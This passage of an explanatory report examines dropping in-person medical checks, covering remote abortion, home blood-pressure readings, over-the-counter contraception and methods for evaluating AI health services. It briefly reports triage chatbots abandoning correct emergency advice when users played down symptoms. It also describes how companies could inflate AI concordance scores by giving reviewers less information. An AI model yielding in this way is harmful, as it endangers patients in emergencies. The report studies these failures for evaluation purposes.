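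*Effectiveness, safety and acceptability of no‐test medical abortion* (Aiken, Lohr and colleagues, 2021) compares the last two months of the old system with the first months of the new one, in which 61% of patients had no scan. It covers 85% of all medical abortions in England and Wales in those periods.

| | Scan for everyone | Scan only if needed |
|---|---|---|
| Abortions | 22,158 | 29,984 |
| Average wait | 10.7 days | 6.5 days |
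| Successful without surgery | 98.2% | 98.8% |
| Blood transfusions | 8 | 7 |
| Ectopic pregnancies found before treatment | 37 | 39 |
| Ectopic pregnancies found after treatment | 2 | 10 |
| Pregnancies later found to be over the limit | 0 | 11 |

The providers recorded no deaths or major surgery in either period, and all 11 women who were further along than expected completed the abortion at home without other complications. Ectopic pregnancies found after treatment rose from 2 to 10, which is worrying but could be chance (*P* = 0.12). If the rise is real, routine scans would have found about seven of the ten earlier, or one for every 2,500 scans that clinics didn't do. Over the same period, patients waited about 126,000 fewer days in total, or about 17,000 days for each of the seven. Some of that reduction may be due to the pandemic, if women sought help sooner for other reasons.

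Aiken and colleagues argue that the important thing is to find an ectopic pregnancy before it does harm, whether or not the woman has taken the pills. Shorter waits may even help, because too little bleeding after the second drug is a warning sign.

The study's main weakness is that nobody actively followed up the patients. The researchers, three of whom worked for the abortion providers, counted the complications reported back to those providers. In a smaller Scottish study, *Telemedicine medical abortion at home under 12 weeks’ gestation*, Reynolds-Wright, Johnstone and colleagues (2021) checked hospital databases for complications among 663 women. They found no transfusions, but at the English rates you would not expect any in a group that small. A randomised trial could have settled more, but the pandemic stopped one after about 125 women had joined, as Reynolds-Wright, Norrie and Cameron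 (2023) describe in *Using telemedicine to improve early medical abortion at home (UTAH)*.

In *Effectiveness and safety of telehealth medication abortion in the USA*, Upadhyay, Koenig and colleagues (2024) studied 6,034 patients of three online clinics. The clinics screened patients with similar questions and scheduled two follow-up contacts with each patient. Text messages, which 72% of the patients used instead of video, were as safe as video. The abortion was complete without further treatment in 97.7% of cases, and 0.25% of patients had a serious complication such as a transfusion or an overnight hospital stay. The drug's US label gives similar figures for in-person care, at 97.4% and less than 0.5%.

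Closer follow-up also revealed more problems. Transfusions were about five times as common as in the English figures, which suggests that some English ones went unreported. Six patients needed treatment for a confirmed or suspected ectopic pregnancy after taking the drugs, about one in 740 patients with known outcomes, compared with one in 3,000 in England. One of them had a rupture and needed surgery. The clinics never learned the outcome for 26% of patients. If those patients had ten times the odds of a serious complication, the overall rate would rise to 1.1%.

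Rates also depend on what researchers count. *Sexual and reproductive health service delivery innovations and adaptations during COVID-19*, a 2025 review, gives a rate of 4.9% for adverse events after remote abortion (range 0 to 18.6%), but that counts additional procedures as well as transfusions and hospital stays. A service should define adverse events before it sees its results.

### Coercion and the argument in court

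None of these outcomes would reveal that someone had pressured a woman into an abortion. Critics of remote provision point out that clinic staff can see a patient alone and may notice bruises, or a partner who answers for her. A clinician on the phone can't tell who else is in the room or be sure who will take the pills.

None of the 1,243 English patients who answered a survey question about privacy said they had been unable to talk in private. This is weak evidence, because a woman whose partner controls her phone is unlikely to fill in a survey, and a woman can be alone during the call and still be under pressure. Aiken and colleagues also did not count how often clinics had detected coercion under the old system, so their study can't show whether the change made it harder to detect. A compulsory visit can itself harm women with controlling partners, who may not let them go. The National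 Domestic Violence Hotline is among the organisations that asked the US Supreme Court to protect remote access, according to *Summary of expert amicus briefs filed in Louisiana v. FDA* (2026) by the ACLU, which campaigns for abortion rights.

The check for coercion therefore needs its own substitute. A clinician could begin with yes-or-no questions that a woman can safely answer while someone is listening, and offer her an in-person appointment without asking why she wants one.

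The court case concerns a US rule that patients must receive mifepristone, the first of the two drugs, in person. The FDA dropped the rule in 2023. According to KFF's *Louisiana v. FDA* (2026), the agency cited published studies, pandemic safety reports and more than five years of data on side effects. In September 2025, under a new administration, it said that earlier decisions had lacked adequate consideration and that recent studies raised safety concerns. An appeals court restored the rule on 1 May 2026, but the Supreme Court blocked that order two weeks later while the case continues. The FDA expects to finish a new safety study in mid-December and report by March 2027, according to ABC News' *FDA says its safety review of abortion pill will continue* (2026).

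Louisiana, which bans abortion, says that emergency care for two women who took abortion pills from out of state cost it $92,000. Two cases can't show how common such emergencies are, or whether an in-person visit would have prevented them. If the visit were required again, KFF expects that some clinics would keep treating patients remotely with only the second of the two drugs, which is less effective and causes more pain and bleeding than using both.

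Better safety data would not end the dispute, because the two sides disagree about *L*. Supporters of abortion rights think the rule's main harm is that the visit keeps some women from having an abortion, while opponents don't consider that a harm.

The US also requires patients to sign an agreement form before they receive mifepristone, and this requirement is easier to judge. RAPS's *Mifepristone study highlights need for more transparency, data collection* describes a randomised trial in which patients who had read and signed the form knew no more about medical abortion than patients who took the knowledge test first. If the form is meant to inform patients, its *e* is close to zero.

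### Blood pressure measured at home

For people whose blood pressure stays high despite treatment, two British trials found that a remote replacement worked better than the routine visit. One of them, TASMINH4, randomly assigned 1,182 such patients to three groups (McManus, Mant and colleagues, 2018, *Efficacy of self-monitored blood pressure, with or without telemonitoring*). GPs adjusted the first group's tablets using clinic readings, as usual. The other two groups measured their own blood pressure for a week each month and sent the results to the practice, one group by post and the other by text message.

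After a year, average systolic pressure (the upper figure) was 140.4 in the clinic group, 137.0 in the postal group and 136.0 in the text group. GPs prescribed slightly more medication for the patients who measured at home, and those patients had no more side effects. McManus and colleagues estimate that differences of this size would prevent about one stroke in five, but they base this on other research because the trial was too small to measure an effect on strokes.

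Two earlier European trials of home readings made blood pressure control worse. Readings tend to be lower at home than in a clinic, but the doctors in those trials used the same target of 140/90 for both, so they undertreated the patients who measured at home. TASMINH4 set the home target five points lower. *Home blood pressure monitoring* (2021), a European position paper, counts the shared target among the earlier trials' major limitations. Even when the cuff and the patient's technique are fine, home readings will fail as a substitute if the service keeps the clinic threshold.

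McManus, Little and colleagues' trial of 622 patients, *Home and Online Management and Evaluation of Blood Pressure (HOME BP)* (2021), also changed how doctors made decisions. Each patient's prescriber agreed three possible drug changes in advance. If home readings stayed above target for two months in a row, the prescriber received an email requesting the next change. After a very high or very low reading, the practice received an alert and the patient was told to call within three days. After a year, systolic pressure was 3.4 points lower than with usual care, at an extra cost of £38 per patient.

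Part of the improvement probably came from correcting a weakness of the ordinary visit, in which a doctor sees a high reading but delays changing the treatment. Prescribers made an average of 1.5 drug changes per patient in the online group and 0.9 under usual care.

Both trials excluded people with atrial fibrillation, advanced kidney disease or a large drop in blood pressure on standing, and nurses screened patients in person before they could join. In TASMINH4, this screening ruled out 86 people because of the drop on standing, which a seated home reading would not have shown. The 68-year-old renewing his ACE inhibitor would need someone to check his pulse and his standing blood pressure before he started measuring at home.

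He might also gain less than a younger man. In HOME BP, patients under 67 improved by 7.7 points more than with usual care, while those 67 and over improved by only 0.4 points more. That was an exploratory analysis, and TASMINH4 found no such difference. But of the people who declined to join HOME BP and gave a reason, 41% had no internet access, and their average age was 73. An online service that replaced the visit would be a barrier for them.

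### A contraceptive pill without a prescription

In May 2023 the FDA asked an expert committee to vote on a question that closely resembles the rule. It asked whether the benefits of letting people get Opill, a contraceptive pill, without seeing a professional exceeded the risks, given how likely they were to use it properly. The FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Joint Meeting* (2023) lists risks including unintended pregnancy, use by people who should avoid the drug and failure to see a doctor when necessary. The committee voted yes, 17 to 0, and the FDA then approved the pill.

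The manufacturer had started with a drug for which *p* is low. Opill contains only a progestin, and such pills have fewer and rarer contraindications than the combined pill. An FDA staff briefing (2023) lists the main groups who would have to rule themselves out or ask first: people who have had breast cancer, have unexplained vaginal bleeding or take medicines that interact with the pill.

The key trial, ACCESS, let 883 people use the pill for 24 weeks guided only by the label. *A review of recommendations, efficacy, and patient safety for over-the-counter norgestrel* reports that 85% said they took it correctly on at least 85% of days. But the FDA found improbable dosing records for about a third of participants, many of whom had reported taking more tablets than they could have. The committee suggested that any repeat of the trial not tie participants' pay to the number of diary entries.

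NCHR's *Testimony at the FDA Advisory Committee Hearing on OTC Access to Norgestrel* criticised the evidence on self-screening. Unexplained bleeding can be a sign of cancer, yet more than half of the participants who had it and had not discussed it with a doctor wrongly decided that the pill was suitable for them. Only 25 people in the trial reported such bleeding. For critical questions, the FDA usually wants the lower end of a 90% confidence interval to be at least 90%. Even if all 25 had chosen correctly, the lower end would have been about 89%, so the trial could not have met that target.

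The committee was less worried because it expected other medical care to catch these problems. Members argued that a woman who has had breast cancer almost always has an oncologist, and that abnormal bleeding is one of the most common reasons to see a doctor. One member was reassured that 72% of participants with unexplained bleeding had told a professional about it. The critics cited almost the same result as a warning, because about a quarter had not told a professional.

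Requiring a prescription can also make contraceptives harder to get. Nearly a third of US women who had tried to get a prescription or refill for a pill, patch or ring reported difficulties, according to company figures in Patient Care Online's *Oral Contraceptive Gets Unanimous Recommendation for OTC Use from FDA Advisory Panel*. The FDA advisory committee thought that people with limited literacy had the most to gain from over-the-counter access because they had the highest risk of unintended pregnancy. However, the trials had the least data on this group.

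Women who get the pill without a prescription could also miss the other care that comes with a visit. *Interest in Continued Use After Participation in a Study* cites research in which women who bought the pill over the counter still went for preventive screening, and kept taking the pill for longer than women with a prescription. Women who choose to buy it over the counter may differ from other women, but there is no sign that they stopped seeing doctors altogether.

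### What the successes share

| | Scan before abortion | Clinic blood-pressure reading | Prescription for the pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the check | Date and locate the pregnancy | Decide whether to change the tablets | Rule out unsafe users |
| Substitute | Questions about dates, symptoms and risks | A week of home readings each month, with a lower target | The label |
| Who still needs a clinician | Anyone at risk of ectopic pregnancy or possibly past the limit | People with an irregular pulse, a drop on standing or advanced kidney disease | Anyone the label tells to ask first |
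| People in the main studies | 52,142 and 6,034 | 1,182 and 622 | 883 |

In each case somebody first worked out what the check was for, which made it possible to build and test a substitute. They also wrote down who should not use it. The abortion clinics and the blood-pressure trials enforced those exclusions themselves, whereas a shop selling the pill leaves them to the buyer. This makes the pill the least certain of the three successes, although its low risk partly makes up for this. Most of the testosterone companies that Dubin tested could not have filled in the third row, because they had no test result at which they would refuse treatment.

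Large numbers matter because a single clinic could not distinguish harms this rare from chance. These cases also don't fairly represent all the checks that services have dropped, because a company that drops a check without tracking what happens to people afterwards has no results to publish.

### Safeguard or barrier

Many clinicians would object that a table like this lists only the purposes someone thought of. The trainee GP who persuaded the vomiting smoker to come in acted on a suspicion that no protocol contained. A woman who comes for a scan may mention that she is afraid of her partner, or the nurse may see that she is ill. The studies would not have shown whether such discoveries became rarer, because they measured complications, blood pressure and missed pills. The blood-pressure trials also kept the visits. Patients in all three TASMINH4 groups saw someone about their blood pressure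 roughly twice a year. That trial is good evidence that a home reading can replace a clinic reading, but it didn't test whether patients can do without clinic visits.

Reformers reply that a benefit nobody can specify could be used to justify any visit indefinitely, while requiring visits keeps some people from getting care. They suspect that habit explains some requirements, such as a scan for ectopic pregnancy before an abortion. Doctors don't routinely scan other pregnant women without symptoms, although Aiken and colleagues put the risk in the general population at about ten times that of women seeking an abortion. McManus and colleagues note that some health systems pay more for face-to-face visits, so income may explain other requirements. Trials of general health checks, which found no reduction in deaths, also support the reformers. But reformers have interests of their own. Opill's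 manufacturer ran the studies of its pill, and online clinics earn money from every patient who doesn't need a visit.

Both sides are partly right, and they disagree mostly about who should have to prove their case. It seems reasonable to ask clinicians what they have found in recent visits that nobody else would have, and to ask reformers how many people the visit keeps away, though often neither side has counted.

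A service can also stop requiring a visit but still offer one. Of Aiken and colleagues' patients, 80% said they would prefer telemedicine in future and 13% said they would prefer to come in. An optional visit keeps almost nobody from care, and people can still use it to raise another concern. It doesn't help people who don't know they need it, such as a man who feels well but has an irregular pulse.

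## Testing the service with cases whose answer is known

A doctor who checked that man's online renewal would also miss his irregular pulse, because the file doesn't mention it. Still, having doctors review such files is an easy way to test an AI service, and the company can then report how often they agree with the AI. High agreement shows that the AI draws the same conclusions as a doctor from the same facts, but not that the service collected the facts a visit would have revealed.

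### How agreement hides a missing check

In a made-up example, an AI service renews ACE inhibitors for 1,000 people without asking for a blood test. For 40 of them, the drug has become unsafe because their potassium is too high, which only a blood test would show. The AI renews all 40 prescriptions. A doctor then reads the 1,000 files and disagrees with 30 other decisions because of something in the file, such as another medicine. The last column shows what would happen if the doctor also had a new blood test from every patient.

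| | Doctor reads the same file | Doctor also has a blood test |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements about facts in the file | 30 | 30 |
| Disagreements about potassium | 0 | 40 |
| Concordance | 97% | 93% |
| Unsafe renewals found, out of 40 | 0 | 40 |

The AI made the same decisions in both columns. Its score is lower in the second only because the reviewer knows more, so a company that wants high concordance has a reason to give its reviewers less information. An alert doctor might ask where the blood results are, but is less likely to if the file has no space for them.

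Concordance also depends on how easy the cases are. If doctors approve 97 of every 100 renewal requests, a program that approves every request without checking it will agree with the doctors 97% of the time.

A disagreement can also be the physician's mistake. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) used 150 primary care cases with a reference diagnosis. An AI system called Doctorina matched the reference in 82% of cases, and physicians matched it in 57%. A company that used those physicians as its standard would therefore have measured a concordance of at most 75% and counted many of the AI's correct answers as errors.

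### Two comparisons with doctors

*Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) compared notes written by Doctronic's AI with clinicians' notes from 500 consecutive urgent-care visits in the US. Doctronic published the study itself and later supplied the AI for Utah's renewal pilot. Each patient first had a text chat with the AI, which wrote a note with several possible diagnoses and a treatment plan. The patient then saw a clinician by video. A second AI, OpenAI's GPT-4, judged whether the two notes agreed. The first diagnosis matched in 81% of visits, and the treatment plans were compatible in 99.2%.

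The clinicians had received the AI's note before they met the patient, so their opinions were not independent of it. The paper acknowledges this and describes its findings as "agreement, not accuracy". Nobody followed up the patients, and all the authors own shares in Doctronic. A physician who reviewed 97 pairs with different first diagnoses preferred the AI's note in 35 and the clinician's in 9. In another 36, the two diagnoses were really the same. But the physician could easily tell which notes came from the AI.

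These clinicians could ask the patient more questions, unlike someone who only reviews files. This mattered in one of the four pairs of notes printed in the paper. A 41-year-old woman had a sore throat, an upset stomach and a headache, and the AI listed a viral infection first. The clinician learned that her daughter had been diagnosed with strep throat a few days earlier, and treated the woman for strep. The AI's note does not mention the daughter. GPT-4 still counted the two plans as compatible, perhaps because the AI had suggested an antibiotic if a test confirmed strep. The omission therefore did not lower the 99.2% figure.

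GPT-4 may also reach the same verdict as a human reviewer for different reasons. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compared AI judges with clinicians who had marked chatbots' medical answers as complete or incomplete. When both considered an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6% of the time.

The health system Cedars-Sinai and the technology company K Health run a virtual clinic in which an AI asks each patient about 25 questions, reads their medical record and suggests a diagnosis, drugs, tests and referrals. A doctor then sees the patient by video and can scroll down to see the suggestions. In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025) found that the AI and the doctor agreed in only 56.8% of 461 visits. This doesn't mean K Health's AI is worse than Doctronic's, because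 they counted a visit as agreement only if the type of diagnosis, the drug and dose, the tests and the referrals all matched, which is much stricter than asking whether two plans are compatible.

They also had experienced physicians rate both sets of recommendations:

| Rating | AI | Treating doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
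| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The AI was stronger on checks that can be listed in advance. It often did better because the doctor had treated a patient without ordering a test that the guidelines call for, such as a urine culture for repeated infections. Doctors also sometimes overlooked warning signs, such as eye pain in someone who wears contact lenses. The doctors were better at handling what came up during the visit, such as a patient changing their story between the questionnaire and the call. They also did better when the diagnosis depended on seeing the patient, and at avoiding needless trips to the emergency department.

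The raters read transcripts of the video calls, so they knew what the doctor had found out after the AI had finished. But they also knew which recommendations came from the AI. K Health paid for the study, and its employees took part in the rating. The difference in potentially harmful recommendations could easily be due to chance.

The comparison also left out 133 visits, about a fifth of those with complete records, in which the AI could not confidently determine whether the patient needed emergency care. The AI is designed to leave such patients to the doctor, which is sensible when a doctor is available. A service without a doctor would have to decide about them itself, and the 77.1% figure does not measure how well it would do so.

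A fairer way to measure concordance is to let each side collect its own information. *Diagnostic Concordance of Telemedicine as Compared With Face-to-Face Care* describes a trial in rural India in which each patient saw one doctor in person and another remotely, in random order and 30 to 90 minutes apart. Neither doctor knew the other's conclusion. A problem that only one doctor notices can show up as a disagreement, but this design still can't reveal a problem that both miss or settle which doctor is right.

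### Writing the cases

Simulated patients avoid both difficulties because the tester has decided in advance what is wrong. A service that renews ACE inhibitors needs at least these four:

| Case | What the patient offers | What the patient says only if asked | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden problem | Wants the usual tablets | Chest feels tight when walking uphill | Refer to a heart clinic |
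| Contraindication | Wants the usual tablets | Trying for a baby | Arrange a different drug |
| Emergency | Wants the usual tablets; chest "a bit tight" today | The tightness began at rest and is spreading to the arm | Send to emergency care now and confirm arrival |
| Ordinary renewal | Wants the usual tablets | Recent tests were normal, nothing has changed | Renew |

Without the ordinary renewal, the test could not detect a service that turns away patients who should get their tablets.

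The script has to specify what the patient volunteers and, unlike in the contraception study, what they hold back. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a patient played by an AI that was instructed to answer only the doctor's questions. An actor needs the same instruction and a prepared answer to "is there anything else?"

The tester should send the same cases to an in-person clinic, because clinics miss things too and the service's miss rate means little without theirs. The clinic has to agree beforehand to receive simulated patients, but its staff shouldn't know when they are coming. An actor can't fake an irregular pulse, but he can carry a card describing it and hand it over only if the nurse starts to take his pulse. The tester can also recruit someone who has the condition. Someone has to cancel any prescriptions and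 be ready to call off an ambulance.

Each visit needs four separate scores, for the questions asked, the diagnosis, the treatment and the referral. In a Chinese study of online consultations, *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, the simulated patients used their screenshots to fill in a scoring form immediately after each visit. The form recorded the share of recommended questions the doctor had asked and whether the diagnosis and prescription were right. The case writers then checked the recordings.

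Testers should submit these cases to an AI service through the same app or website that its patients use. Testing the underlying model with a special prompt can be misleading. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* reports that changing only the required form of the answer could move a model's result on a single case from 0% to 100%. Using the real app also tests the alerts and the people who are supposed to read them.

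### How many cases are enough

If a service misses a share *m* of dangerous cases, the chance that it passes *n* independent cases in a row is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss, the tester needs

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *m*), or roughly 3 ÷ *m*

| True miss rate | Cases needed for a 95% chance of at least one miss |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

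By the same rule, a service that passes all *n* cases could still have a true miss rate as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. For example, Hayat and colleagues found no invented diagnoses or unsupported treatments in 500 notes, but they calculated that the true rate could be up to 0.7% of patients.

These numbers assume that every case is a new test. Software tends to handle the same script in the same way each time, so repeating it adds less information. If the tester runs each script *k* times, and ρ is the correlation between the results of those runs, then

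effective number of cases = *n* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ]

If 30 scripts are run ten times each and results from the same script have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 visits count as only about 55 independent cases. A perfect score would then rule out miss rates above about 5%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent cases would allow, so writing more scripts is better than repeating a few.

Comparing the service with a clinic takes even more visits. The tester needs about 200 independent visits to each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 20% and 10%. If the rates are 10% and 5%, the number rises to about 435 each. Most teams can therefore use simulated patients to find frequent failures, but not to show that a service is as safe as a clinic when serious errors are rare.

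### Commercial telemedicine a decade ago

Two American studies from 2016 show what this method can uncover. They describe companies as they were between 2013 and 2016, before AI could take over the consultation.

For *Variation in Quality of Urgent Health Care Provided During Commercial Virtual Visits* (2016), Schoenfeld, Davies, Marafino and colleagues trained 67 people to act as patients with one of six common illnesses. The trained patients completed 599 visits to the eight virtual-visit companies with the most web traffic. According to Medical Xpress' *How is the quality of care in a commercial virtual visit?* (2016), 372 visits were by video, 170 by phone and 57 by web chat.

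The doctors took a complete history and made a complete examination in 69.6% of visits, and named the correct diagnosis in 76.5%. But their key decisions about treatment and tests followed the guidelines in only 54.3%. The worst company managed 34.4% and the best 66.1%. The illness mattered even more:

| Illnesses | Decisions that followed guidelines, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Strep throat, low back pain | 74.6% to 96.5% |
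| Viral sore throat, sinusitis | 12.8% to 82.1% |
| Ankle pain, repeated urinary infections | 3.4% to 40.4% |

The urinary infection cases show why diagnosis and treatment need separate scores. Doctors diagnosed these infections correctly in 91% of visits, the highest rate for any of the six illnesses, according to the urgent-care journal JUCM. If the test had scored only diagnosis, the companies would have appeared to do best on urinary infections.

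Jeffrey Linder, who co-wrote an editorial on the study, told Fortune (2016) that it is harder to get a test done after a remote visit. That led to worse care for ankle pain and urinary infections, for which the doctors should have ordered a test, but better care for back pain, for which they should not have.

Schoenfeld and colleagues found no significant difference between video, phone and web chat, although 57 chats are too few to rule one out. For these illnesses, the choice of company seems to have mattered more than whether the doctor could see the patient. The study had no in-person comparison, so it can't show that clinics would have done better.

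In *Choice, Transparency, Coordination, and Quality Among Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine Websites and Apps* (2016), the dermatologist Jack Resneck and colleagues tested websites and apps that treat skin disease. They wrote six cases and illustrated them with publicly available photographs, according to the patient-safety organisation ECRI (2016). Sixteen services replied, in 62 encounters. None asked for identification or questioned the photographs.

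The services did reasonably well when a photograph was enough for a diagnosis, but badly when they needed to ask a question. One patient had acne caused by polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal condition linked to infertility and diabetes. UCSF's *Many Consumer Telemedicine Sites Put Skin Disease Patients at Risk* (2016) explains that every service that replied missed the condition because none asked about facial hair or irregular periods. Another patient sent pictures of syphilis and said he suspected psoriasis, and all but one of the services that replied recommended psoriasis treatment. The Hospitalist reports that services wrongly told patients a lesion was harmless 21% of the time.

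Other checks were often missing too. The clinicians prescribed drugs in 31 encounters but explained the side effects in only 10. In 14 cases the drug could be risky in pregnancy, and they mentioned this in 6. The service asked for the name of the patient's own doctor in only 23% of encounters and offered to send that doctor the records in 10%.

Sixty-two encounters are too few to rank the services, and again there was no in-person comparison. A dermatologists' association, whose members compete with such services, paid for the study. But the ovarian syndrome result doesn't depend much on the number of encounters. No service asked the question that would have revealed the condition, so a reviewer reading those files would have seen ordinary acne.

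Researchers have since sent simulated patients to Chinese platforms and to companies selling contraceptives and testosterone. *Standardizing Quality of Virtual Urgent Care* describes how NYU Langone Health in New York has used them to train doctors for its virtual clinic. Researchers have also used simulated patients to test AI. In *Quality and Accountability of ChatGPT in Health Care*, trained people presented nine diseases to ChatGPT three times each in August 2023. Its first diagnosis was right in 18 of 27 attempts, but in 23 it suggested an unnecessary or harmful drug. It sometimes gave different answers to the same case. ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, a model that is long out of date.

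*Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) reports on 120 simulated telehealth visits. Primary care doctors scored 84% on diagnosis and 90% on management plans, while an AI that could see and hear the patient scored 73% and 82%. Those gaps are uncertain because each group had only 30 visits. Some of the largest gaps were in asking about past illnesses and about symptoms elsewhere in the body, which is how a doctor finds problems the patient hasn't mentioned.

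### When real people do the typing

Unlike actors, real patients often don't know which facts matter. In a randomised study by Bean and colleagues (2025), members of the public used chatbots to assess medical cases. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) reports that diagnostic accuracy was 94.5% when the models read the cases directly and 34.5% when laypeople had to describe them to the models. It attributes most of the drop to incomplete or wrong information from the users.

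A rough calculation shows what this means for a test without users. If a model can be right only when it gets the facts it needs, then

accuracy with users = share of conversations that convey those facts × accuracy when it has them

Only about 37% of the conversations conveyed enough, since 34.5% is about 37% of 94.5%. A perfect model would have raised the result by two points, from 34.5% to about 37%. A company that tests its model only on written cases therefore measures the part with the least room for improvement.

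A service can raise the other term by asking more questions. Breda and colleagues, most of them at Google, invited Fitbit app users to discuss real symptoms with a chatbot and randomly assigned 13,917 people to one of its five versions. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before settling on a diagnosis and were on average 27.6% more accurate. A standard list of medical questions worked about as well as questions chosen by the AI.

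The researchers counted the AI as accurate if its top five diagnoses included the one the participant later reported receiving from a clinician. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and some of those diagnoses may have been wrong. The AI also did better than doctors who read the same conversations. Those doctors couldn't ask their own questions, so the comparison shows that the AI was better at interpreting the answers but doesn't show that it would have taken a better history.

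The version that let users lead ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an old model by late 2026. Newer models may do better, but most of the latest tests cover only part of the problem. In November, *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, and found that the patient's manner of speaking did not change the diagnosis. This is reassuring for patients who describe all their symptoms awkwardly, but not for those who leave out an important one, such as chest pain.

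Patients can also talk a chatbot out of a correct answer. *SIM-UT* (2026) used simulated users in several languages to test triage chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma, a medical model. The chatbots recognised emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy and suspected meningitis at first, but tended to back down when the user played down the symptoms, for example by saying "it's basically stopped". Some resisted once but gave way later. Rules in the prompt helped but did not solve the problem, and some failures came from the software around the model. A test script for an emergency therefore needs several turns in which the patient keeps giving reasons not to go to hospital.

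Simulated users make it cheap to run thousands of such conversations, but they may be too predictable. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) compared AI-simulated participants with real ones in behavioural trials and found that the simulated responses varied less. Simulated users may therefore never give the unusual answer that a form can't handle. A team could use them to find out how its service fails, then test it with a smaller number of real people to estimate how often it does.

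Real patients also react in ways that no scripted case would reveal. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), researchers gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot in addition to their doctor, and 17% used it. Using it reduced the chance of getting a prescription by 27 percentage points, raised diagnostic testing by 16 points and lowered return visits within two weeks by 7 points. Patients with access were also less satisfied and less inclined to follow medical advice. Fewer return visits could mean patients recovered sooner or trusted the doctor less.

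## Comparing outcomes with in-person care

The researchers randomly chose which of those patients could use the chatbot, so they could attribute later differences between the groups to the chatbot. Most services never run such a trial and are open to anyone who wants to use them. Researchers later compare their patients' records with those of people who saw a doctor in person. These comparisons cover thousands of real patients, including those who forgot to mention something. But the groups usually differed before receiving care, and the records omit anything nobody noticed.

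### Who chooses which channel

Since 2016, patients who book a primary care appointment online with Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, a health system with more than 4 million members, have had to choose between an office, phone or video visit. *Treatment and Follow-up Care Associated With Patient-Scheduled Primary Care Telemedicine* (Reed, Huang and colleagues, 2021) examined 2.18 million of these visits from before the pandemic. People aged 65 or over made 23.2% of the office visits but only 5.7% of the video visits. Patients with a chronic condition such as diabetes made 31.3% of the office visits and 15.9% of the video visits.

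Researchers can adjust for age and chronic illness, which are in the medical record, but usually not for how ill a patient felt when seeking care. Suppose that 5% of people with a mild cough and 20% of people with a severe one need another visit within a week, whichever channel they use. If 90% of online patients and 60% of in-person patients have a mild cough, then 6.5% of online patients and 11% of in-person patients would need another visit. The online service would look safer even though the channel made no difference. Comparing patients of the same age would correct this only to the extent that age predicts how severe the cough is.

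The bias can also make an online service look worse than it is, if many of its patients come because they are getting sicker and their own doctor couldn't see them.

### Ways to make the groups comparable

Many studies use insurance claims, the bills that doctors and pharmacies send to a patient's insurer. A claim lists the date, the diagnosis and the test, treatment or drug. Researchers match each online visit with in-person visits by patients of similar age, region and diagnosis, and compare what happened next. Because the insurer pays for care in many places, the claims show when a patient of an online company goes to a clinic the next morning.

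Matching on diagnosis can bias the comparison because the doctor under assessment chose the diagnosis. If an online doctor records a cold as sinusitis to justify an antibiotic, researchers will pair the visit with a real case of sinusitis, and the prescription will look correct.

A comparison inside one health system avoids some of these problems. The same doctors often work in both channels and use the same records, so a careless company or a missing history can't explain a difference in outcomes. The records also contain test results and blood-pressure readings, which claims usually lack. But patients still choose their channel, and researchers can't track those who go to a hospital outside the system.

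In a natural experiment, something other than the patient's choice determines who can use the service. Between 2008 and 2015, some health plans in Minnesota began to cover direct-to-consumer (DTC) telemedicine and others did not. *Evaluating the association between expanded coverage of direct-to-consumer telemedicine and downstream utilization* uses this to study care for urinary infections and sinusitis, with a method called difference-in-differences:

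effect = (after − before, in plans that added coverage) − (after − before, in other plans)

The calculation includes everyone in a plan who had one of these infections, so it isn't skewed by who chose to go online. It does assume that care in the two sets of plans would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

Diabetes care during the pandemic shows why studies of telemedicine need to include a comparison group of patients seen only in person. *The Impact of Telemedicine on Quality of Care for Patients with Diabetes* compared how well patients met five standards before and after March 2020. Among telemedicine users on Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, the odds of meeting four of the five fell by about 36%, though with a wide margin of error. The odds fell by 40% among Medicare patients who had only in-person care, so the pandemic is a more likely cause of the decline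 than telemedicine.

Natural experiments need many patients because most people in a plan never use the new service. If 5% of those with an infection go online, and this raises their chance of a follow-up visit by 4 percentage points, the plan's overall follow-up rate rises by only 0.2 points. If that rate was about 6% to begin with, researchers would need more than 200,000 infections in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

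### Online companies and respiratory infections

Most comparisons of DTC companies with clinics deal with colds, sore throats, sinusitis and ear infections, which account for about a third of the companies' visits, according to Medical Xpress (2022). Viruses cause most of these illnesses, so prescribing a needless antibiotic is a common mistake, and researchers can detect it in insurance claims. The best-known studies cover visits between 2012 and 2019, so they are out of date as a description of the companies, but they remain useful for what they show about measurement.

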